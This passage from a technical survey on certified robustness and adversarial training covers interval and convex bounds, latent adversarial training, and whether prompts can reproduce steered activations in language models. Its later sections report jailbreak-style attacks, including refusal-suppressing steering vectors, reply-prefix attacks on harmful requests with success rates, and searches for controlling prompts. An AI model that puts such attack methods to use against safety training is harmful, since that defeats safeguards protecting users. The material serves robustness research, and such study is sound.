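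The boxes can be far too large, because intervals don't capture the relations between activations. Suppose two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, the hidden layer computes $h=(x_1+x_2,\;x_1-x_2)$, and the output is $y=h_1+h_2$. Since $y=2x_1$, its true range is $[-2,2]$. IBP correctly computes that $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie in $[-2,2]$, but then adds the two half-widths to get $[-4,4]$ for $y$. An output of 4 would require $h=(2,2)$ and therefore $x_1=2$, which is not allowed. The reachable set of $h$ is the same diamond as in the example with two principal components, and IBP replaces it with the surrounding box. If safety requires $y$ to stay below 3, this network is safe, but IBP cannot certify it.

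Multiplying the two linear layers together before computing any intervals would remove the error here. Gowal and colleagues do this at the end of the network, where they merge the last linear layer with the comparison between two logits. Earlier layers usually have a ReLU between them, which prevents merging, so the errors accumulate. According to *CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark for certified training, these errors grow exponentially with depth.

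IBP is therefore nearly useless on an ordinary network, and Gowal and colleagues make it useful by training on the bound itself. Their loss is

$$\kappa\,\ell(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z,y),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $z$ contains the logits for the unaltered image and $\hat z$ the worst-case logits from the box. Training starts with $\kappa=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$, which is ordinary training, then slowly lowers $\kappa$ to 1/2 and raises $\varepsilon$ to its target.

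Training adapts the network until the boxes lose little precision. Gowal and colleagues checked this with an exact solver, which searches through the on and off states of the ReLUs and can settle any case given enough time. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$, IBP alone could not rule out an error on 68.44% of test images, and the solver reduced this only to 67.96%. With $\varepsilon=2/255$, the boxes were looser, and the solver reduced the figure from 55.88% to 49.98%.

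### Convex outer bounds

A covering set can be smaller if it keeps some of the relations that boxes discard. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, keep every linear layer exact and relax only the ReLUs. Suppose the value $a$ entering a ReLU lies between $\ell<0$ and $u>0$. The true output is $z=\max(a,0)$, whose graph is a bent line. They allow any $z$ in the triangle around that line:

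$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z\le \frac{u\,(a-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

If $\ell$ and $u$ have the same sign, the ReLU is always on or always off, and no relaxation is necessary.

In the example above there are no ReLUs, so this method gives the exact range. Now put a ReLU after each hidden value, so that $y=\max(h_1,0)+\max(h_2,0)$. The true maximum is 2, and IBP still gives 4. For the convex bound, $\ell=-2$ and $u=2$, so each ReLU output is at most $(h_i+2)/2$. Adding the two gives

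$$y\le\frac{h_1+h_2+4}{2}=x_1+2\le 3.$$

The convex bound proves that $y$ never exceeds 3, which IBP could not do. It is still 1 above the true maximum because it includes ReLU outputs of $(1.5,\,1.5)$, which no allowed input produces.

Finding the worst point in such a set means solving a linear programme for each image and each wrong class. Solving them all would take too long, so Wong and Kolter use the dual problem, where any feasible solution gives a valid bound, even if it isn't optimal. A single backward pass through a slightly modified network produces one. The same procedure computes $\ell$ and $u$, one layer at a time. If these are loose, the adversary can choose activations in later layers that no actual input produces.

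On MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.1$, Wong and Kolter's network makes errors on 1.80% of unaltered test digits, compared with 1.07% for an ordinarily trained network. PGD raises its error to 4.11%, and the certificate proves that no attack within the ball can raise it above 5.82%, so the true worst case is between these two numbers. For the ordinarily trained network, PGD reaches 81.68% and the bound is 100%, which rules out no error rate. Wong and Kolter also compared their bound with ones that multiply the expansion of each layer, as the Lipschitz radius does, and found that those were typically looser by many orders of magnitude.

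The tighter set takes much longer to compute. Gowal and colleagues timed one pass through the MNIST training data for a small network. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, IBP took 3.5 seconds, adversarial training with 7 PGD steps took 8.5 seconds, and a later, faster version of the convex method took 2 minutes.

Training with the tighter set mostly did not produce better networks. IBP reduced the best published bound on worst-case error from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.3$, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$. The convex method did better only on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=2/255$. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation by Jovanović and others that tighter relaxations make the training loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. So the best covering set for checking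 a finished network need not be the best one for training it. Convex bounds are still useful where boxes do badly, and *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) gives the example of $\ell_2$ adversaries against convolutional networks.

### Attacks inside a covering set

Training on a loose upper bound lowers a network's accuracy because the network learns to withstand activations that no allowed input produces. Several methods therefore compute a covering set for the early layers and then run an ordinary attack inside it. This is latent adversarial training in which researchers derive the perturbation set from the allowed inputs instead of choosing a radius by hand.

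Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, call their version convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT). It begins as ordinary adversarial training on the input. The first layer is then frozen, and the attack moves to a convex set that covers the first layer's outputs, while the later layers learn to withstand it. The same thing happens at the next layer, and so on through the network. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020), which adopts this scheme, writes the set at layer $i$ as

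$$\{\,a_i+A_i e \;:\; e\in[-1,1]^{m_i}\,\}.$$

This shape is a zonotope, the image of a cube under a linear map followed by a shift. In the running example, $a=0$ and $A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$ give the diamond exactly. ReLUs make both this set and the convex bound inexact.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* that COLT's early layers stay frozen, so they aren't trained to keep the covering set small, and the later layers have to tolerate the resulting imprecision. Training is also slow, taking almost two days for a four-layer network.

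Mao and colleagues' own method, TAPS, trains both parts of the network together. It propagates a box through the first part with IBP, then runs PGD inside the resulting box, with a separate attack for each wrong class. When the second part had only one ReLU layer, using a single attack on the overall loss instead reduced a digit classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 97.94% to 31.47%.

To train the first part, TAPS needs the derivative of the attack's result with respect to the edges of the box. This derivative is not well defined, so Mao and colleagues substitute their own rule. Each coordinate of the point that PGD finds passes its gradient to the nearer edge, in full if it lies on the edge and not at all if it lies halfway between the two edges. The first part then learns to produce boxes whose points are less harmful, and the second learns to handle the unreachable points that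 remain.

An attack inside a covering set gives no guarantee, because its result can be above or below the true worst case. IBP and the convex bound never understate the true worst case. Researchers can still certify a network trained with COLT or TAPS by running a verifier on it afterwards. The guarantee then comes from the verifier, and the training method affects only how many images the verifier can certify.

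The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies from Mao and colleagues' comparison. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. SABR finds an adversarial image and propagates a small box around it. STAPS starts the same way but switches to PGD partway through the network.

| Training method | Training loss compared with the true worst case | Clean / certified accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Clean / certified accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
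|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Never lower | 66.84% / 52.85% | 48.94% / 34.97% |
| COLT | Higher or lower | 78.4% / 60.5% | 51.7% / 27.5% |
| TAPS | Higher or lower | 75.09% / 61.56% | 49.76% / 35.10% |
| SABR | Higher or lower | 79.24% / 62.84% | 52.38% / 35.13% |
| STAPS | Higher or lower | 79.76% / 62.98% | 52.82% / 34.65% |

Mao and colleagues took the figures for IBP, COLT and SABR from earlier publications, so small differences may come from the network or the verifier. But at 2/255, every approximate method beats IBP by at least 7 points of certified accuracy and is also more accurate on unaltered images. At 8/255, the advantage in certified accuracy disappears, and COLT does clearly worse than IBP. SortNet, whose special activation functions limit how far any input change can move the output, has the best certified accuracy at that radius in the same comparison, 40.39%.

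TAPS normally multiplies its own loss by the IBP loss, which keeps the boxes small. Mao and colleagues also tested training without the IBP loss. On MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.3$, the usual method gave 94.01% accuracy under attack and 93.62% certified accuracy, with about 7 seconds of verification per digit. Removing the IBP loss barely changed accuracy under attack (94.50%), but certified accuracy dropped to 17.50%, and verification took about 14 minutes per digit (on the part of the test set that could be processed in two days).

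### Covering a list of synonyms

Covering is in one respect easier for text, because the allowed changes are discrete. Suppose an adversary may replace each word of a film review with any word on a short list of synonyms. Each word then has finitely many reachable embeddings, which we can list. We cannot try every combination, since a review has $6^{108}$ on average, according to Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*. But if we put a convex set around each word's reachable embeddings, the sets together cover every combination.

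Dong and colleagues use the convex hull, which is the smallest convex set that contains all the synonyms. If $v_1,\dots,v_T$ are the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, the hull consists of all weighted averages

$$\hat v=\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j v_j,\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1.$$

Putting all the weight on one $v_j$ gives an actual substitution. For a word with one synonym, the hull is the line segment between the two embeddings. The smallest box that contains both usually extends in every dimension of the embedding space. A ball of fixed radius around the word may exclude the synonym, and a ball large enough to include it also contains every other point at the same distance from the word.

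Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), uses gradient steps on the weights $w_j$ to find a perturbation, then trains the model on it. Most weighted averages do not correspond to words, so the attack includes a penalty for spreading weight over several synonyms. The hull is a covering set, but the search takes only ten steps and can miss the worst point. ASCC therefore does not guarantee robustness, and its results are accuracies under attack.

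The table shows results for an LSTM (an older type of language network) that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The genetic attack evolves a population of altered reviews, and PWWS replaces the most influential words one at a time.

| Training | Unaltered reviews | Genetic attack | PWWS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Attack within a ball | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
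| Bounds on a box | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| ASCC (attack within the hull) | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

The ball did badly even though Dong and colleagues tried several radii and reported the best. The comparison between hull and box is harder to interpret because the box method, by Jia and others, trains on IBP bounds, whereas ASCC trains on an attack. The difference may therefore come from the training loss as well as from the shape. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, ASCC led the box method by only about 1 to 5 points. On BERT, a larger language model, ASCC raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.2% to 77.5%.

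Unreachable points also reduce robustness here. When Dong and colleagues removed the penalty on mixed words, a convolutional network's accuracy under the PWWS attack fell from 75.7% to 61.6%. Without the penalty, the training attack can use its few steps on mixtures that no text produces, so the model is trained less against real substitutions.

Much of the protection seems to come from the encoder. ASCC also trains the embeddings, and Dong and colleagues copied these into a new LSTM, froze them and trained the rest in the ordinary way. This LSTM was 73.4% accurate under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% with standard embeddings. This is plausibly because training moves synonyms closer together, which shrinks the reachable set for every head that uses the embeddings. In the extreme case, all connected synonyms get the same embedding. No allowed substitution can then change the output,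 so the guarantee needs no verifier, but words that are only indirectly related also get merged. This method was 71.3% accurate both with and without an attack, lower than ASCC in both cases.

### What a guarantee costs

By 2026, the leading methods for certified training still use boxes, which they mix with attacks. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

$$(1-\tau)\,L_{\text{PGD}}+\tau\,L_{\text{IBP}},$$

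a weighted average of a value that never overstates the worst case and one that never understates it. Melis and colleagues replace the PGD part. Their network still sees attacked images, but it learns to reproduce the predictions that an adversarially trained teacher makes on the unaltered ones. They report the best certified accuracy so far for ReLU networks on several benchmarks. Matching the teacher's logits gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than matching its hidden features.

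Verification now limits progress as much as training does. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) calls it a major bottleneck, since better training has little practical value if nobody can verify the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time. The competition included 60 test cases from six networks trained with MTL-IBP, and a leading verifier had failed to settle some of these cases within a substantial time limit. According to the notes to Balunovic and Vechev's earlier code, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can take several days.

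The images and networks remain small. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, on machines with four H100 GPUs each. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tests a tighter relaxation on networks with up to about 1.05 million parameters. Gowal and colleagues used larger networks in 2018, with up to 17 million parameters, but the guarantees were weak on harder data. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with $\varepsilon=1/255$, their network labelled 16% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 6%. An adversarially trained network of the same design labelled 48% of unaltered images correctly and 30% under PGD, but with no guarantee.

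The loss of clean accuracy is also large on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, STAPS is about 34 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in design, but design alone can't explain a gap that large.

Extending these methods to a chatbot's prompts would require much larger covering sets, because an adversary who appends a suffix can choose any token at each position, not just one from a short list of synonyms. The convex hull at each of those positions would have to contain the embeddings of the whole vocabulary and every mixture of them, and the model would have to behave safely throughout the hull. Small balls around the token embeddings avoid this problem, but like the small balls around prompts' states, they may contain no other text, in which case robustness within them guarantees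 nothing about other text.

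## Can every internal state be produced by some input?

Text prompts cannot produce every internal state, because a language model accepts only finitely many prompts and its layers could hold infinitely many states. But an adversary who can feed in arbitrary vectors in place of tokens can produce every state in most current transformers. Two recent theorems are compatible, although they seem to conflict, because the first allows arbitrary vectors as input and the second allows only prompts. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that the standard transformer block is surjective, which means that every vector in its output space has an input that produces it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that activation steering almost surely puts a model into a state that no prompt produces.

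The answer affects how we should interpret a successful activation attack. If the attack works only at internal states that no input can produce, we learn nothing from it about attacks on inputs.

### When any vector can be an input

Most current transformers normalise a vector before each attention or MLP layer and add the layer's result to the original vector:

$$g(x)=x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

Here $f$ is the attention or MLP layer, and $\mathrm{LN}$ is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a fixed length and then applies a learned scale and shift. Applying $\mathrm{LN}$ before $f$ is called pre-LayerNorm. For every $x$, $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ lies in a ball of fixed radius. Since $f$ is continuous, there is a constant $M$ such that the block changes its input by at most $M$ in norm.

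In one dimension, a bounded continuous correction cannot stop the output from running from minus infinity to infinity as $x$ does, so the output passes through every number on the way. For more dimensions, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: every continuous map from a ball to itself leaves at least one point where it is. To reach a target state $y$, they define

$$F(x)=y-f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

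The norm of $F(x)$ is at most $\lVert y\rVert+M$, so $F$ maps the ball of that radius into itself and has a fixed point $x^*$. Then $x^*=y-f(\mathrm{LN}(x^*))$, which rearranges to $g(x^*)=y$.

The proof works for any weights, for whole sequences of vectors, and for other normalisations with bounded output, such as RMSNorm. A chain of surjective functions is surjective, so the result extends from one block to the whole stack of a GPT-style model. Without the normalisation, surjectivity depends on the component.

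| Component | Surjective for almost all weights? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with ReLU or GELU | No | If all the weights into one output are positive, that output has a lower limit |
| Attention | No | For some ranges of weights, the second output stays bounded whenever the first does |
| MLP or attention with pre-LayerNorm | Yes, for all weights | The fixed-point argument |
| Linear attention (Retention) | Yes | A related topological argument |

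A "no" in the table means that a set of weights with positive volume gives a network that is not surjective. Other weights may still give a surjective network, and it can be hard to decide whether a given network is surjective. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that this problem is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks with a single output. If such a network has no biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the network is surjective if it outputs at least one positive number and one negative number. Checking whether it ever outputs a positive number is equivalent to verifying whether its output always stays at or below zero. Deciding surjectivity is therefore closely related to the verification problem that limits certified training.

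Jiang and Haghtalab tested their theorem on GPT-2. They took 20 sentences from 2025 news articles, which the model could not have seen in training, and 25 sequences of random words. For each, they used gradient descent to search for input vectors whose final-layer states decode to that text. The search succeeded for all 45, taking about 10 seconds per token. They conclude that a model's ability to output a copyrighted sentence is weak evidence that it learned the sentence, at least when someone has chosen the inputs freely.

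We can conclude little about input perturbations from this theorem, for three reasons. The most important is that the theorem allows inputs of any size. An input perturbation has norm at most $\varepsilon$, but the input that the proof uses to turn the state $g(x)$ into $g(x)+\eta$ may be as far as $2M+\lVert\eta\rVert$ from $x$. Surjectivity means that an adversary with no limit on perturbation size could reach the whole space, but it doesn't determine which states are reachable from a small ball of inputs.

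The theorem also concerns a single pass through the model, with the adversary choosing the vector at every position. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that its conclusion no longer holds when the model feeds its own output back in. The network's output at each position differs from the input at that position by at most some constant $C$. If the first output vector $b_1$ becomes the next input, the second output $b_2$ must satisfy $\lVert b_2-b_1\rVert\le C$, so no choice of starting vectors can produce a pair of outputs further apart than $C$.

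Finally, a chatbot's users enter discrete tokens, and Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks with prompts. They still argue that, in theory, safety training cannot prevent harmful output on the architectures they study. Their proof doesn't establish this for a text-only chatbot. The proof is more relevant to systems with continuous inputs. For example, in a diffusion model that generates images without adding randomness along the way, every possible image has some starting noise that leads to it, although an attacker would have to control that noise.

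### When the input must be text

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. Each one produces a single point in the space of last-token states, and a finite set of points has no volume. The same is true of all prompts up to any fixed length. If we draw a state at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that some prompt produces it exactly is zero.

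Steering does not pick a state at random, so Mishra and colleagues need more than this count. They describe steering at a given layer as

$$\tilde r_i=F(\tilde r_{<i},\,\tilde s_i)+\lambda v,$$

where $\tilde r_i$ is the steered state at position $i$, $F$ computes it from the earlier states and the current token $\tilde s_i$, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ sets its strength. They then prove three results for vectors chosen in increasingly deliberate ways.

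If $v$ is random, steered states almost surely match no prompt's natural state at any position. For example, when steering affects only one layer, a steered state matches a natural state only if the added vector equals the difference between two natural states. There are finitely many such differences, so a random vector almost surely equals none of them.

Researchers usually compute $v$ by averaging the model's states over each of two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtracting one average from the other. Because $v$ depends on the same weights as the prompts' states, it might systematically equal the difference between two states. It does when each set contains a single prompt, because adding $v$ to one prompt's state then gives exactly the other's. Mishra and colleagues prove that with at least two prompts in each set, $v$ almost surely does not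 equal the difference between any two states.

Their third result covers an adversary who chooses $v$ so that the steered state for one prompt matches the natural state for another at one position. The two states almost surely differ at the next position. A prompt could therefore reproduce steered behaviour through identical states only if an event of probability zero occurred at each further token.

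The proofs extend the argument by which Nikolaou and colleagues showed that different prompts almost surely have different states. A transformer with smooth activation functions such as GELU is a real-analytic function of its weights, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. The squared distance between two prompts' states is then real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, so finding one choice of weights that gives the prompts different states rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in the last token, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off all the layers and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ earlier, they set one attention head to copy the first differing token to the end. Random initial weights almost surely lie outside the set where the distance is zero. Gradient descent doesn't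 move them into that set, because a gradient step almost never maps a region with volume to one without.

Mishra and colleagues apply this to the distance between a steered state and a natural one, and construct weights that make that distance positive. For the vector computed from contrasting prompts, they assume that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Taken literally, this is false for chat models, whose templates open every prompt with the same tokens. The conclusion is probably still right, since it requires only one suitable choice of weights, but the proof as written does not quite cover prompts that use a chat template, which is the usual case.

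The third result also depends on adding the same vector at every position. The activation perturbations in latent adversarial training can differ between positions, so an adversary could reproduce another prompt's states by adding the difference between the two prompts' states at each position. A perturbation ball can contain such points, but following the loss gradient does not specifically lead an attack to them.

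The two theorems are compatible because a sequence of vectors can exactly reproduce a steered state that no prompt can. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) draws the same distinction for invertibility: transformers are invertible if their inputs are restricted, but not for arbitrary inputs. The difference in reachability therefore arises at the embedding table, where text becomes vectors. An embedding perturbation of unlimited size can reach any state that a perturbation to a deeper layer can, but one limited to the small radii that researchers use in practice usually cannot.

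### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues looked for matching prompts in three small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and another that induces an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each.

SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a prompt from its hidden states. Each state depends only on the current token and those before it, so SipIt can recover one token at a time. It tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one produces the observed state, fixes that token, and moves to the next position. The number of trials is at most the prompt length times the vocabulary size. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SipIt recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Testing tokens in random order instead took 3,890 seconds.

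SipIt recovered the original prompts in all three models when Mishra and colleagues gave it natural states, but it failed at the first token every time they gave it steered states. The first state depends only on the first token, and they tried every token in the vocabulary. So, within the tolerance they allowed for numerical noise, no prompt of any length reproduces the whole steered sequence starting at the prompt's first token. A prompt might still reproduce it later on, after some introductory text.

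Mishra and colleagues also took the closest token at each position and ran the resulting text as a prompt. This was usually the original prompt, sometimes with small differences, and the model always responded as it would without steering. Nikolaou and colleagues' theory predicts this for small steering vectors, because they prove that SipIt still recovers the prompt if the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce at that position. Mishra and colleagues found the same with much stronger steering.

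Mishra and colleagues also tested prompts with introductory text, placing examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the test request. They used between 1 and 64 examples and measured how far the natural states at the request and the reply were from the steered states. In Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, even though the model complied more often with 32 or 64 examples. The trend was weaker in the other models. They conclude that the examples and the steering vector overcome refusal through different mechanisms.

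That conclusion needs better evidence. A long introduction changes a state in many ways unrelated to refusal, and total distance includes them all. The examples could move the state along the refusal direction just as steering does, while the other changes push the states further apart. Measuring movement along the steering vector would separate these effects.

An automated prompt optimiser also failed, mostly producing prompts with instructions to repeat part of the steered answer. Mishra and colleagues also placed 1 to 15 freely chosen vectors before the prompt, but even these did not reproduce the steered replies. This doesn't conflict with Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem, which requires control of the vectors at every position, including those of the prompt.

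### A steering attack and an attack on the reply

Mishra and colleagues then compared steering with an attack that controls how the model's reply begins. They used 572 harmful requests and counted an attempt as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of common refusals. One model was a version of Llama-3-8B trained with latent adversarial training (LAT).

| Model | No attack | Control of the reply's start | Steering |
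|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.559 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.498 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.161 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.397 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B with LAT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

The last row shows that a model can resist an attack on the text and still be vulnerable to steering. If tested only by steering, this model would seem barely safer than the original (0.910 compared with 0.990), although LAT reduced the success of the text attack from 0.928 to zero.

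However, this result comes from one model and one simple attack. A success rate of zero doesn't show that the model resists every prompt, so it doesn't establish how far apart the two worst cases are. In the six other models, both attacks succeed most of the time. The scoring is also crude, because it counts more than half of Qwen's ordinary replies as successes, and a reply can avoid every phrase on the list without containing anything harmful.

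### Why an exact match is too strict a test

The theorem that no prompt exactly matches a steered state does not rule out a prompt that makes the model behave the same way, because different states can produce the same behaviour. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that two wordings of the same question almost surely have different states at every layer, yet a model often answers both alike.

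Mishra and colleagues' own experiments show that the same output can come from different states. When they asked Llama-3.2-1B to copy out a steered reply, it did so word for word, although its states did not match the steered ones. This is a trivial way to get the reply, since the prompt already contained it. Mishra and colleagues also accept that prompts may break a model's safeguards without imitating steering, so their summary that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt" claims more than they prove.

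An activation attack can come close to a real failure even if no prompt produces the exact state it finds, as long as some prompt produces a nearby state. Suppose the loss at a steered state is $\ell$ and changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. A prompt whose state lies within distance $r$ then has a loss of at least $\ell-Kr$, which is close to $\ell$ when $r$ is small. Mishra and colleagues call this possibility ε-closeness and leave it for future work.

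Even if a randomly chosen internal state has probability zero of being produced exactly by any prompt, some prompt may still produce a state close to it. Similarly, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely irrational, but there are fractions as close to it as we like. But prompts are finite in number, so the states they produce cannot come arbitrarily close to every state. How close they come depends on how many there are and how they are spread out.

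Counting prompts and states gives a rough idea of how many states prompts can nearly match. In a model whose states contain 2,048 numbers, there are about $10^{616}$ possible combinations of signs. The $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens can match only a negligible fraction of these, so most states are not close to any state that a short prompt produces. But prompts of 132 tokens outnumber the sign combinations. If we divide the range of each number into 100 intervals, prompts outnumber the resulting cells at 872 tokens, well within the length that current models accept. There are therefore enough long prompts for near matches to be common, but whether they are depends on the model, because the prompts' states may crowd into a small part of the space.

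Safety ultimately depends on which outputs prompts can produce. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied this using control theory in *What's the Magic Word?*. They define the reachable output set for a text $x_0$ as all the outputs the model can give when a prompt $u$ of at most $k$ tokens is added to the text. They call a model $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a dataset if at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the target outputs are unreachable with such prompts. The model always picks its most likely next token, so its output is deterministic.

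Bhargava and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and searched for short prompts to place in front of them, using three language models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. Prompts of at most ten tokens could make the model produce the passage's real next token at least 97% of the time, and any of the 75 tokens that were originally most likely at least 85% of the time. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely tokens into the most likely one. These figures are lower bounds, because a search can miss prompts that work. They also derived an upper bound on the reachable outputs of a single attention head, using the singular values of its weight matrices.

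These results show that an exact match matters little when the target is a single token. The set of states that short prompts produce has zero volume, but it reaches most of the regions where one of the 75 most likely tokens ranks first. The same percentages may not hold for a full reply to a harmful request, which is much longer and which the model's safety training discourages.

### Rounded numbers

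The limited precision of computers weakens the probability-zero theorems. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible patterns, so a state of 2,048 such numbers has about $10^{9{,}864}$ possible values. There are more possible prompts of 2,100 tokens than that, so some of them must share exactly the same last-token state. The claim that every prompt has its own state therefore cannot be strictly true for long prompts on a real computer. Limited precision also means that a prompt might match a steered state exactly, although this isn't guaranteed.

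These coincidences seem too rare to matter in experiments. Nikolaou and colleagues reduced the weights of three models to four bits and still found no two sampled prompts with the same state. The smallest distance between final-layer states grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. SipIt recovered 50 ten-token prompts without error from each of two models with four-bit weights. Mishra and colleagues repeated their steering test on a four-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B, and the steered states remained far from those of any token. Both groups reduced the precision of the weights but did not store the activations in four bits.

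### Near matches in image classifiers

Images are much closer to continuous inputs, and for them there is direct evidence of near matches. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started from a source image $I_s$ and tried to give it the internal state of an unrelated guide image $I_g$. If $\phi_k(I)$ denotes the activations at layer $k$, they solved

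$$\min_I\;\lVert\phi_k(I)-\phi_k(I_g)\rVert_2^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert I-I_s\rVert_\infty\le\delta,$$

usually with $\delta$ at 10 of 255 brightness steps, slightly more than the common 8/255 ball. The altered images still looked like the source, with almost no visible trace of the guide.

They tested 100 random pairs of photographs on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, and targeted a layer near the output. The network never gave an altered image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's, although the attack had not used labels. On the other networks and datasets they tried, altered images received the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

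The states were also close. For 71% of the pairs on CaffeNet and 87% on GoogLeNet, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of the guide's class. Sabour and colleagues compared the new states with those of nearby natural images, using a local statistical model and the directions to neighbouring points, and found that the new states did not look unusual. The attack was less effective at early layers, where it needed larger pixel changes and the altered image's state remained a mixture of source and guide. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) notes that early layers keep enough information to reconstruct an image, yet small changes can fool the network. It suggests that both can be true because adversarial noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images.

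In these networks, a small pixel change can therefore do roughly the same thing as an activation perturbation that moves one image's activations in a deep layer towards another's. The experiment used only targets that real images produce, so it doesn't show that pixel changes can reproduce a perturbation in an arbitrary direction. It also used ordinarily trained networks, and adversarial training may make this harder.

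A ball around the source image's state in a deep layer must extend nearly as far as the state of an unrelated photograph if it is to contain every state that the allowed pixel changes can produce. It is therefore likely to contain the states of many images with other correct labels.

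## Does training on activation perturbations protect image classifiers?

Training on activation perturbations has made image classifiers moderately harder to fool with altered images. The gains that held up under strong attacks came from methods that also perturb the input, and some networks trained on input perturbations alone have done as well or better. Most of the evidence dates from 2017 to 2023, and much of it comes from tests on CIFAR-10 images with each pixel changed by up to 8/255.

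### Reusing the previous batch's gradients

Early work perturbed hidden layers to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Szegedy and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Goodfellow and colleagues about whether this helped. Sankaranarayanan, Chellappa and colleagues (2017) returned to the question in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, using deeper networks and a perturbation that takes almost no computation.

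A network trains on images in batches, and each weight update already requires the gradient of the loss at every layer. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues store the signs of these gradients and add them to the activations of the next batch:

$$h_l(x^{t})\;\to\;h_l(x^{t})+\epsilon_l\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{h_l}L(x^{t-1})\big).$$

Here $t$ is the batch number, and $\epsilon_l$ depends on the range of the gradients at layer $l$. The stored gradients come from other images, usually of other classes. Even so, using them to perturb all the layers of an ordinarily trained network at a strength of 0.2 cut accuracy from 92.4% to 14.2%, compared with 33.9% for a one-step attack on the input. Adding the stored gradient to the input alone had almost no effect.

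Training with these perturbations improved accuracy on unaltered images, from 91.5% to 94.1% for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and from 56.1% to 59.2% for AlexNet, an older classifier, on ImageNet. The benefit grew when the researchers also perturbed deeper layers, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested.

The results for robustness were less favourable. Under a one-step input attack with $\epsilon=0.1$, an ordinary network was 34.7% accurate, the network trained on hidden perturbations 68.4%, and a network trained on one-step input perturbations 77.1%. At $\epsilon=0.02$, the network trained on hidden perturbations was slightly ahead of the one trained on input perturbations, 88.0% to 86.4%. But Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not test any of these networks with PGD, so the figures are little evidence of worst-case accuracy.

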